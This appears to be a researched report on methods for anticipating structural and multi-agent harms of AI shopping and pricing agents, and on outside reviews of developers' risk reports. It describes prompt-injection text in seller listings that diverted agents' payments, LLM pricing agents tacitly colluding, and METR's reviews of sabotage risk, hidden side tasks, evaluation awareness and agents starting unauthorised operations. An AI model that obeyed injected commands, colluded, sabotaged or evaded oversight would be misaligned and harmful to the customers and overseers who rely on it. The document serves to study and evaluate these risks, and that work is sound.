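Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines structural harm more exactly. A harm is structural if it arises from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's design would not have prevented it. The flash crash is hard to classify under this definition. A more cautious program at the mutual fund company would probably have prevented the crash that afternoon, but the market would still have been vulnerable to the next large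 sale. Arguably, then, one party could have avoided the crash, but the vulnerability was structural.

*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) argues that people worry about relying too heavily on a powerful AI system but pay less attention to the chain of events that leads to it. For the example agent, the chain might start with customers who stop comparing prices because the agent does it well. Shops then close their telephone lines because few people call, banks redesign their payment systems around agents, and price comparison websites shut down. Each decision is reasonable, and an analyst who looked only at the first year would find nothing wrong, but after five years switching off a faulty agent would leave millions of people without an easy way to shop.

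Google DeepMind's paper describes structural risks as a much bigger category than the others. It concentrates on misuse and misaligned AI because structural risks often need solutions tailored to each case, including new norms or institutions that one developer can't create. This is reasonable if somebody else deals with structural risks, but if every developer does the same and no regulator takes over, nobody analyses them before release.

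A developer's own organisation can also create structural risk. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) draws on three technological disasters to argue that organisations can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure, without negligence or malice. The example agent's developer might release an update despite one minor warning. Nothing goes wrong, so the next release has two warnings, and eventually the staff regard five as normal, even though every release has the required signatures. Three disasters can't show how often this happens, because they leave out organisations that drifted without a disaster or corrected themselves in time. The possibility of drift is still a reason to include the developer's managers in the STPA diagram.

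### Scenarios built from known patterns

In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) use scenarios to look for harms that arise when many AI agents interact. They first collected examples of such risks from earlier research. They then described two settings, an electricity grid and a social welfare system, and worked out how known patterns of group behaviour might appear in each. They also developed a notation called Agentology for drawing the agents and their interactions. They gave each risk a name and an abstract description, and sorted the risks into categories.

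In the electricity grid, the patterns include herding, where trading agents all move the same way and make prices volatile, and tacit collusion, where sellers keep prices high without agreeing to. The researchers also consider chaotic prices and agents that develop their own ways of communicating. In the welfare system, the pattern is implicit social scoring.

Analysts can use these patterns to look for harms in other systems. For the example agent, herding would mean many agents rushing to one seller. The shops' pricing programs might tacitly collude if each one learned that cutting prices only makes the others follow. Implicit scoring might begin when shops' software records which customers' agents press hardest for refunds and shares this with other shops. A customer could then find it hard to buy shoes because of a reputation that nobody decided to give her.

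The method starts from patterns that researchers already know, so it is better at finding familiar harms in new places than at finding new kinds of harm. A scenario shows only that a harm is conceivable, but simulations with many agents can test whether the pattern appears under given conditions. Darius and colleagues stress that systemic risks depend on the setting, so a developer can't just copy the list for an electricity grid. They also point out that some of these harms are sudden, like a blackout, while others are gradual, like the polarisation they think social media has caused.

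### Workshops on second- and third-order effects

A first-order effect of the example agent is that people spend less time shopping. A second-order effect might be that fewer people visit town centres, and a third-order effect that cafés there close. In workshops, people with different kinds of knowledge try to trace such chains together.

*Second and Third Order Effects of A.I.*, from the Aspen Institute's technology programme, Aspen Digital, describes a two-and-a-half-day meeting it held in Hawaii in August 2024 for people from technology, universities, philanthropy and the arts. As a warm-up, the participants picked technologies from the past 75 years, such as home air conditioning, the washing machine and GPS, and traced their indirect effects. They then tried to do the same for AI.

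The participants did trace some longer chains of consequences. In one, AI takes over the simple tasks that junior staff learn from, so the next generation of experts never gets trained. In another, personal AI tutors lead more families to teach their children at home, which leaves people with fewer shared experiences. But according to the report, the group kept returning to first-order effects and near-term remedies, and its attempt to imagine more distant ones "was not fully realized". The warm-up was much easier because the participants already knew the outcome.

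The number of chains also grows quickly. If a product has five direct effects, each of those has five consequences and each consequence has five more, there are 125 chains to consider. If every link has an even chance of being right, only about 16 of the 125 will come true, and nobody can tell in advance which ones.

The Consilience Project, an online publication that criticises narrow ideas of progress, proposes a more structured exercise called yellow teaming. A red team attacks a plan or product to find out how it could fail. A yellow team assumes that the product will work and asks what else it will affect over its lifetime. The team asks who will gain power, what people will do more or less of, what existing habits will disappear, and how competitors will respond. It also considers every use the design makes possible, including uses the designers did not intend. The project gives the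 example of Twitter, which began as a place for short posts and became a useful tool for propaganda because anonymous accounts and automated programs could spread a message quickly.

The essay recommends that, before this stage, designers ask whether the problem needs a new product at all, try to remove its cause, and look for an existing technology that would do. If people want the example agent mainly because refund forms are confusing, simpler forms might solve the problem without any messages to shop owners. This advice is most useful before a company has spent a billion dollars on a model.

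Yellow teaming would probably have led somebody to ask about propaganda on Twitter. It is less clear that the team would have singled it out from dozens of other worries, or that the company would have changed its product. The essay claims that the process could have produced a totally different kind of social media, but that claim relies on hindsight, as Aspen Digital's warm-up does.

### Do these methods find real harms?

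Of these methods, STPA has the best evidence, and it comes from ordinary software. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects and judged that an analysis done at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a good result for less than one working year, and the incidents were real. But it is easier to spot a cause after the incident, and one of the pilot's two authors had also co-written the STPA handbook. Investigators have used a related method to explain the Fukushima nuclear accident and the 2008 financial crisis, but this doesn't show that the method would have predicted either of them.

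No one seems to have published a count of how many of the harms predicted in the workshops and scenarios later occurred. Researchers could test the methods fairly by giving several teams the design of a product as it stood on its release date and having each team use a different method. It would be hard to find people who know enough to do the analysis but haven't heard about the product's later problems. The count would have to include false alarms as well as harms found, since a team could catch every harm by listing everything.

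### When to stop listing

Analysts can finish an STPA analysis because the diagram contains a limited number of instructions. If the example agent's diagram has 30, the four questions produce 120 cases to check. But these cases cover only what is in the diagram, so if the analysts left out the software that rival sellers will build, none of the 120 will involve it.

An analyst can estimate how many harms remain unfound with a technique that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams work separately, one finding 30 harms and the other 20, with 15 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's harms, so it probably found about half of all the harms, which makes the total about 40. Together the teams found 35, leaving about five that neither noticed. This assumes that what one team misses is unrelated to what the other misses. Two teams of engineers from one company tend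 to miss the same things, so their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Adding a shop owner to one team would help more than adding a third team of engineers.

The severity of the losses also affects when to stop listing scenarios. Mylius suggests starting with the losses people most want to avoid and tracing only the unsafe actions that could lead to them. He adopts the advice, from an inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft in Afghanistan, that such work should stay focused on action. Once several new scenarios in a row call for safeguards that the developer already plans to build, listing more is unlikely to change the decision. With a shared stock count, for example, the reasons the copies might rush to one seller matter much less.

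The analysts should put harms they have not identified in Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category and assign that category a probability. They should reopen the list when the system changes. If the developer later lets the agent sell goods as well as buy them, copies of the same model will be on both sides of a deal, and the old diagram has no line connecting one copy to another.

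## What do simulated markets and societies of AI agents show?

Before release, a developer can put thousands of copies of the example agent in a simulated market and see whether they rush to one seller.

### How a simulation works

Researchers simulated societies long before language models existed. In a 1971 model by the economist Thomas Schelling, two groups of agents on a grid move or stay depending on their nearest neighbours, and even mild preferences about those neighbours can produce sharp segregation. Schelling used no data from real cities, so the model couldn't predict segregation in any of them. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator*, call Schelling's model an existential experiment because it tests whether a set of rules can produce an outcome at all.

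Newer simulations replace the fixed rules with language models. Each agent has a role, such as shopper or shopkeeper, a goal written in ordinary words and some form of memory, often notes the model writes for itself. The environment stores the facts of the simulated world and enforces its rules, such as who can see which prices. In each round, the agents read what the environment shows them and choose an action. The environment checks that each action is allowed, works out the results and shows them to the agents before the next round.

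Researchers then change one element, such as the number of sellers, keep the rest the same and run the simulation again. Because a language model's answers vary, they run each version several times and compare the averages. They can also go back to the middle of a finished run, alter one agent's notes and continue from there, which is impossible with human subjects.

### Magentic Marketplace

Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) built *Magentic Marketplace*, an artificial market in which AI agents shop on behalf of customers and other AI agents sell on behalf of businesses. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent can search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay. All the customers, menus and prices are synthetic.

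The researchers scored each purchase by what the customer gained. A customer values a complete order at twice its average price, and an order missing even one required item or feature is worth nothing. Suppose a customer wants boots with free returns, and such boots cost $80 on average. She values them at $160, so she gains $90 if the agent buys them for $70. If it buys a $60 pair without free returns, she loses $60.

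When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. When the agents had to search for themselves, increasing the list of results from three to 100 cut customers' gains by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could choose from.

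The most consistent fault was a preference for whichever offer came first. Agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for businesses that respond first, but the advantage was smaller in the mildest case, where GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time.

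Suppose the example agent is choosing among three shops that sell the same boots, and each shop's price is equally likely to be anywhere between $70 and $100. The cheapest offer averages $77.50, while the first to arrive averages $85, so this habit costs the customer an average of $7.50, which goes to the shops. A shop that wins by answering quickly also has little reason to charge less, so prices may rise across the market, and shops would spend money on faster replies that don't benefit customers.

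The researchers also let dishonest businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions, such as fake awards, invented reviews and commands disguised as system instructions. Shoppers running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 were almost unaffected, but when shoppers ran on GPT-4o or two small open models, the disguised commands often diverted every payment to the dishonest business.

A developer who found these faults would have good reason to delay the release, because they are serious and some are easy to fix. The software could collect offers for a minute and show them to the model together, and the developer could then rerun the market to check whether this helped. The new list might cause its own problem, since one small model, Qwen3-4B, picked the third of three identical restaurants in the search results 57% of the time.

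The experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a real market. Nobody in the simulation learns from experience, whereas a real restaurant that kept losing orders would change its prices or its software. The models are also from 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

### High prices without an agreement

In *Magentic Marketplace*, the sellers' prices came from the synthetic data. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) instead tested two AI agents that set the prices of competing products for 300 rounds. Before every round, each agent saw both sellers' recent prices, its own sales and profit, and its notes from the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention cooperation or reveal that the other seller was a computer. The agents could not exchange messages.

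If each product costs $1 to make, the demand formula that Fish and colleagues used gives a competitive price of about $1.47, at which neither seller can gain by changing its price alone. A single owner of both products would charge about $1.92.

| Prices | Seller A's profit per round | Seller B's profit per round |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $22 | $22 |
| Both charge $1.92 | $34 | $34 |
| A charges $1.65, B charges $1.92 | $41 | $20 |

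If sellers A and B both charge $1.92, A can earn an extra $7 in one round by cutting its price. If B retaliates and both end up at $1.47, A earns about $11 less in every later round. A seller that expects retaliation does better by keeping its price unchanged, so prices can stay high without an agreement.

Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, using GPT-4, and both sets led to prices above the competitive level. One set repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability, while the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. The first set led to clearly higher prices than the second, and to total profits close to those of a monopoly. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the first set and GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was $1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly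 price, and the average profit was about 40% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

To find out why, the researchers searched the agents' notes and found that most sentences about price wars recommended avoiding them. They went back to early rounds, replaced an agent's notes with one of these sentences and let the agent set a price. This raised prices by about 4 cents on average, while sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered them by about the same amount. The notes therefore influenced the prices, although each replacement also erased the agent's other notes, which may account for part of the change.

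The researchers also tried an instruction that should have lowered prices. They told the agents that early profit was better than late profit, because a seller who cares less about the future has less to fear from retaliation. The average price hardly changed, at $1.685 compared with $1.689 before, and the agents mentioned price wars in their notes 1.7 times as often. A developer or regulator who read the instructions without running the market would probably have predicted lower prices and fewer mentions of price wars.

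Other set-ups have produced similar results. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of several products to supply ended up dividing the market between them. Fish and colleagues also mention an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which agents could communicate and did so to collude.

### How the set-up changes the result

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested a harsher market in which the cheaper seller gets every customer. Most of the standard pricing programs they tried ended up charging close to cost. Language models did so in one set-up but not in another.

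In the first set-up, the model set a price every round after reading the full record of past rounds, including its rival's prices. Two such agents kept prices high. In the second, the model read a summary every 25 rounds and assigned probabilities to a list of possible prices, and software used those probabilities to draw the actual prices. Two of these agents soon cut their prices to nearly the lowest on the list.

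The researchers changed the features one at a time in a market where the sellers' products differ. Having the model give probabilities instead of a single price left prices high. Hiding the rival's price or replacing the full record with a summary lowered prices most. Agents discussed the rival in 96–99% of their notes when they had the full record and could see its prices, and in 3–6% when they had a summary and could not see its prices. Each version had only five runs and the results varied widely, so Bichler and colleagues treat them as evidence about the cause, not as precise measurements of the effect.

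They point out that economic theory already allowed for both results. In theory, when the same sellers meet repeatedly, anything from competitive to nearly monopoly prices can last, but the theory doesn't predict which prices a particular pair will reach. A simulation produces one answer for each set-up, but the answer can change with the set-up.

This matters for a release decision because the developer often doesn't choose the set-up. A company that sells a finished pricing tool can hide rivals' prices from the model and test the result. A company that releases a general-purpose model can't know what records customers will give the model. If it tested only the second set-up, it would conclude that its model competes on price, but customers who used the first would get the opposite result.

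### Habits that spread through a population

Simulations with more agents can show how a behaviour spreads. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired up agents within groups of 24 to 200. Each agent in a pair picked a name from a list, and both gained points if the names matched. Although each agent remembered only its own recent rounds and didn't know it belonged to a group, whole groups settled on a single name.

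Groups also favoured some names over others even when agents tested alone showed no preference. The preference arose from the interaction, so testing agents one at a time would have missed it. A small number of agents that always gave the same alternative name could switch the whole group to it, and the number needed depended on the model.

The names were harmless, but the same process could spread a mistake. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that agents may create a false consensus by repeating one another's errors instead of checking them. They consider this a danger even when one organisation controls all the agents, and conclude that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". For example, copies of the example agent might pass a false report that a shop has gone bankrupt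 to shops' agents, then treat it as confirmed when those agents repeat it.

The size of such an outbreak is very hard to predict. Suppose each agent that believes the report convinces r others on average. If r is below 1, the outbreak dies out after reaching 1/(1 − r) agents on average for every agent that starts it.

| Others convinced by each agent (r) | Average number of agents reached |
|---|---|
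| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 1 or more | no limit except the size of the population |

If r is 0.9 in a simulation, give or take 0.1, the predicted outbreak could therefore be anything from five agents to nearly all of them. r also depends on who talks to whom, which a developer has to guess before release. The simulation is still useful for comparing safeguards. If making agents check a report with the shop reduces r from 0.9 to 0.5, outbreaks become about a fifth as large, and the developer has a good reason to add the check even if neither figure is exact.

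### Do simulated people behave like real ones?

When a simulation's participants are AI agents, a developer can include the model it intends to release, so at least that participant is real. But a release also affects customers, shop owners and bank staff, and language models have to imitate them in the simulation.

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues tested how well a language model can imitate particular people. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, gave the model each transcript and asked it to answer the General Social Survey as that person. Its answers matched the person's 69% of the time. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their earlier answers 81% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the headline result of 85%. Imitations given only basic facts such as age, sex and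 political views scored 71% on the same measure.

A later study by Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) was less encouraging. It compared digital twins, which are language models that imitate particular people, with the people themselves in 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes. The average correlation was about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The two results are compatible because much of Park and his co-authors' result came from a standard survey of lasting attitudes, while the twins faced a range of new situations. Predicting how people will react to a new AI agent is closer to the twins' task.

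The twins also varied less than the real people. Suppose 99 of 100 shop owners ignore an agent's forty messages and one closes her shop because of them. If the simulated owners all behave much like the typical one, none of them will close. For predicting rare harms, this lack of variation is worse than random error, because a bigger simulation doesn't correct it.

Few researchers make such comparisons with real people. A 2025 critical review by Larooij and Törnberg found that many simulations with language models were judged by whether the behaviour looked believable. This is weak evidence, because language models are trained to produce believable text. Xue and colleagues explain that in older simulations, a very simple model could leave out how the real world works, while a detailed one needed data and knowledge that researchers often lacked. Language models make it easy to add detail, but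 that detail may come from their training and not from the market the developer is trying to predict.

### Economic world models

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies*, propose building simulations of whole economies, which they call economic world models, and correcting them against real data. The basic formula is

next state = T(current state, intervention)

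The state includes prices and employment, each agent's money and beliefs, and the rules of the market. T stands for one step, in which agents update their beliefs and act, the market combines their actions into new prices, and the rules may change. To study a release, a developer could run the model once with the new AI system as the intervention and once without it. The difference between the runs would be the predicted effect.

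Han and colleagues explain why this is harder than predicting the motion of planets, which don't react to predictions. If a developer published a forecast that boots would sell out, customers would rush to buy them, which could make the forecast come true.

One paper sorts simulations into six levels. At the lowest, agents follow fixed rules. Higher levels add agents that adapt, agents that run on language models, agents that change their own strategies, and institutions that change their rules. At the highest level, software keeps comparing the simulation with real events and corrects it when it drifts. The paper's survey of existing work found that most systems were at the lower levels and that continuing checks against real data were rare.

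The proposal would therefore add the step that most simulations lack. It doesn't solve the problem of a new product, because nobody can observe an economy that contains the product before its release. A model that reproduces last year's prices can still be wrong about an agent that nobody has used. Han and colleagues themselves caution that reaching a higher level doesn't guarantee consistent answers to "what if" questions.

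### A partly sealed economy for agents

Another approach is to let agents make real trades in a market with limited connections to the rest of the economy. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper written mainly at Google DeepMind, uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of markets where AI agents trade with one another. Its permeability is how much events inside it can affect the outside, and vice versa. In a fully permeable sandbox economy, agents take part in the ordinary economy, and a crash like that of May 2010 could spread.

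They don't recommend sealing the sandbox completely, because agents that can't buy anything outside it would be useless. They suggest, among other things, giving agents a separate currency and controlling its exchange for ordinary money. They also expect that agents for high-risk sectors may have to pass tests in a sealed sandbox first, while low-risk ones may not.

Suppose the example agent's customers want to spend $50 in each of 10 million conversations, or $500 million a day, and the exchange lets only $20 million a day out of the sandbox. If a fault makes every copy buy the wrong goods, at most $20 million of ordinary money is lost that day. But on a normal day, the limit blocks 96% of what customers want to buy. A limit of $250 million would block only half, though a bad day could then cost up to $250 million. A regulator could start with a low limit and raise it as evidence accumulated,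 which would make the sandbox a form of staged release.

Like a spending limit on each conversation, a currency limit does nothing about harm done by the messages that agents write.

Tomašev and colleagues also see a political obstacle, because permeability results from everyone's choices together and no single company or government controls it. A developer that limited its own agent to $20 million a day would lose customers to one that didn't. The researchers therefore expect a large and highly permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless companies and governments coordinate.

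### What bank stress tests do differently

Financial regulators also simulate possible crises. Each year, the United States Federal Reserve describes a severe recession and calculates how much large banks would lose in it. In the 2025 test, unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by 33%. The Federal Reserve projected that the 22 banks tested would together lose about $550 billion and still have more capital than the rules require. The results help determine how much capital each bank must hold.

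In a bank stress test, the regulator chooses a recession bad enough to matter and asks whether the bank would survive it, without estimating how likely it is. Simulated markets of AI agents can address the same kind of question. A regulator could publish a standard market with dishonest sellers, sudden shortages and rival agents, run every new shopping agent in it, and restrict the release of any that lost too much of its customers' money. This would stop companies from choosing an easy market for their own tests.

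Banks are much easier to simulate, though. Regulators have detailed records of banks' loans and decades of data on how many borrowers default when unemployment rises. An AI developer has no such history for a new agent.

Even with good data, a stress test can miss a danger its designers left out. In July 2011, the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed a European test of whether banks had enough capital. In October it needed a government rescue because it could no longer borrow the short-term money it relied on, which the test hadn't examined. Stress tests also tend to examine banks one at a time, so they are worse at showing how one bank's emergency sales push down the prices of assets that other banks hold. Simulated markets of agents are designed to show such reactions, and regulators could use them alongside stress tests.

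### Whether it can happen and how often

Simulations can already establish that a harm is possible. The pricing experiments, for example, showed that language models can keep prices high without being told to. Simulations can also suggest which part of a set-up produces the harm, as with the visible rival prices, and so which safeguard to try first.

Simulations of AI agents can't yet estimate how often the harm will occur after release. Suppose a developer runs a simulated market 20 times and prices end up high every time. By the rule of three, competitive prices would occur in at most about 15% of further runs of that market. That limit applies only to one set of instructions, one demand formula and one way of showing the agents past prices. To forecast how often prices will be high after release, the developer would also need to know how common that set-up will be among real sellers and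 how closely the simulated market resembles theirs, and more runs wouldn't show either.

A clean result is also weaker evidence than a bad one. A single harmful run proves that the harm can happen under those rules, but 20 clean runs don't rule it out in set-ups that nobody tried. The best use of a simulation is therefore to search for set-ups that cause harm, change one element at a time to find out why, and then look for the same conditions in the real market. For example, if shops already let software read one another's prices every minute, the developer has reason to worry about high prices even before it can estimate how high they will go.

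## Who checks the analysis, and what do the checks find?

A developer can replay old conversations, work through a risk model and run a simulated market, and still reach the wrong answer because of a mistake in the analysis. The chance of such a mistake is part of the risk, and outside reviewers can reduce that chance.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that this is only the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The full chance has two parts:

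P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

In their example, a report estimates the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. The argument behind that estimate has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of a disaster is one in 1,000. The chance that the argument is flawed and a disaster happens is therefore one in a million. This makes the total risk about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. If the report had put the chance at 10%, the same doubts would hardly change it.

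Serious flaws are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They treat this as a minimum, because many flawed papers are never retracted. Flaws can enter through the theory, the model or the calculation. The designers of an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out reactions in one form of lithium, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected.

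The paper's best example is a particle accelerator in New York State, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Some people feared that it might produce a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists put the chance below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument had a 0.3% chance of containing one. The argument did contain an error, because the physicists had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to observe an Earth that had not survived. The collider ran for five years before two researchers noticed. Their corrected figure was even lower, below one in a trillion per year.

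That case also shows where the formula is weakest. Nobody knows how likely a disaster is if the argument against it fails, so an analyst can get almost any total by choosing that probability. Ord and colleagues concede that it is the hardest term to estimate, but they think anyone who sets it very low should have to give a reason.

They answer several other objections. Extra uncertainty could also lower an estimate, but when the stated chance is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. Their own argument could be wrong too, but even someone who thought it 90% likely to be wrong should raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in 10 million. The formula also doesn't forbid everything. There is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

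Independent checks shrink the second part of the sum. Suppose the example agent's safety analysis has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw. If a reviewer who catches 70% of such flaws finds none, that chance falls to about 3%. If a second, equally good reviewer with unrelated blind spots also finds none, it falls to about 1%. A second reviewer who reads the same documents and makes the same assumptions as the first would lower it much less.

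### The Reactor Safety Study

The Reactor Safety Study, published by the US government in 1975, was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power stations. The study estimated that a given reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years. Its executive summary estimated that, with 100 reactors running, an accident killing 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteorite killing that many.

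The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group reported in 1978 that it could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in them. Data on some failures were poor, and human behaviour and failures with a common cause were hard to quantify. The reviewers also found that the calculations were hard to follow and that the executive summary described the study poorly. In January 1979, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable.

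Lewis's group called the study a substantial advance and recommended that regulators use such assessments more widely. But its review came three years after the study was published, and by then supporters of nuclear power had been quoting the meteorite comparison in public debate.

### METR's first review of a risk report

In October 2025, Anthropic published a practice risk report on its Claude models, with one review by its own staff and another by METR. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that the models would act harmfully on their own and so contribute to a later catastrophe.

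METR spent about two months reviewing Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its staff read the full, unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, samples of test data and some internal evidence about the models' abilities. They also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on tests of dangerous abilities. They then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. They interviewed only one and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

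Anthropic first said that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to leave out its real reasons. When METR, which was reviewing the report, asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version has 3 significant and 9 minor ones, mostly because Anthropic revised its report in response. The remaining significant issues were that the model might pursue bad aims without writing them down, that evaluation awareness might have affected the alignment tests more than Anthropic allowed for, and that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage. The reviewers still agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the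 model wasn't capable enough to do much harm. They couldn't directly verify some of the figures Anthropic gave them, including its estimates of how much computing power had gone into each model.

### Right conclusion, weak evidence

The 2026 reviews covered Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model, and were more critical. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but raised two major objections. The alignment tests might have missed problems, since METR knew of misbehaviour that the tests hadn't caught, and Anthropic had very little evidence that set an upper limit on what the model could do by itself.

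Finding a flaw in one experiment can lower a reviewer's confidence in the others. Anthropic told METR privately that an experiment on the model's ability to carry out hidden side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at these tasks than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about hidden side tasks, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

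In May, METR reviewed a different Anthropic report, on the danger that AI could automate scientific research. The harshest criticism in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is of the survey of 16 employees that was Anthropic's main evidence. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

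- The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, the result would have looked the same as if they had all thought it was 0.1%.
- The survey's title and introduction told staff that it would help decide whether the model had crossed a threshold, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".
- Five people first gave a more worrying answer, and Anthropic followed up with those five. Checking only the worrying answers can correct mistakes in one direction but not in the other.
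- Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model had crossed the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question.

The reviewers also objected to the structure of Anthropic's argument, which was that the danger was low because the model couldn't fully automate AI research. A model that did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people chose the direction could still speed up progress enormously.

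METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating an important field of research. The March review also gave weight to several weeks of use without major incidents (METR, 2026). Evidence from public use doesn't exist until after release, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to release a model. Judged as a pre-release analysis, the report on automated research reached a conclusion that its evidence didn't support.

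Anthropic corrected enough between the February and March versions of its report on sabotage for METR to drop two significant and six minor issues, and METR expected the company to correct the description of the survey too. METR published both the original and the updated reviews and advised readers to use the originals, which describe the reports as Anthropic first wrote them. Readers who saw only the updated reviews might overestimate how good a developer's first attempt usually is.

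Anthropic's August report raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to rud.is. On automated research, Anthropic concluded that its models had not reached its early warning threshold, which 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026) describes as the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Crossing it would call for stronger safeguards.

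### Reviewing an argument and assessing a risk

All of these reviews started from a case the developer had written. A reviewer can check whether each claim follows from the evidence, but the developer has already chosen the claims. Suppose the example agent's developer argues that the agent can't overspend. A reviewer might confirm every step of that argument and never ask about the shop owner with forty messages. Something similar could happen with Anthropic's August report, whose main list of dangers leaves out cyberattacks. Zvi (2026) called this omission odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

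In an independent assessment, outsiders choose the questions and run tests themselves. METR tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents working inside the companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and private information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small operations of this kind, but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down.

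The companies had no right to approve the published assessment, but they could redact their own private information and leave at any time without METR telling the public. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company started and then withdrew. METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

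An independent assessment isn't always better than a review of the developer's analysis. Outsiders who start from nothing may spend weeks learning what the developer already knows, while reviewers with a written argument can go straight to its weakest point. But reviewers can inherit the developer's blind spots, and independent assessors can miss what nobody shows them. Because the two methods fail in different ways, a regulator that has the resources for both would learn more from using both than from two reviews.

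### Access, redaction, payment and time

METR's access to Anthropic has varied from one review to the next.

| Review published | What the reviewers could use from Anthropic | Anthropic's rights before publication |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Full report, internal review, test samples, written answers, one structured interview | Review under a nondisclosure agreement |
| March 2026 | Full report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redaction and veto |
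| May 2026 | Survey questions, details of internal monitoring, material from the previous review | Redaction and veto |
| 20 October 2026 | Internal version of the report only | Redaction and veto |
| 5 November 2026 | Private version of the report and extensive other private data | Redaction |

Anthropic never used the veto against these reviews. The only redaction in the first four reviews was a rewording of one minor issue in March. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review as relatively lightweight. An unused veto can still affect what reviewers choose to write, and outsiders cannot measure that effect.

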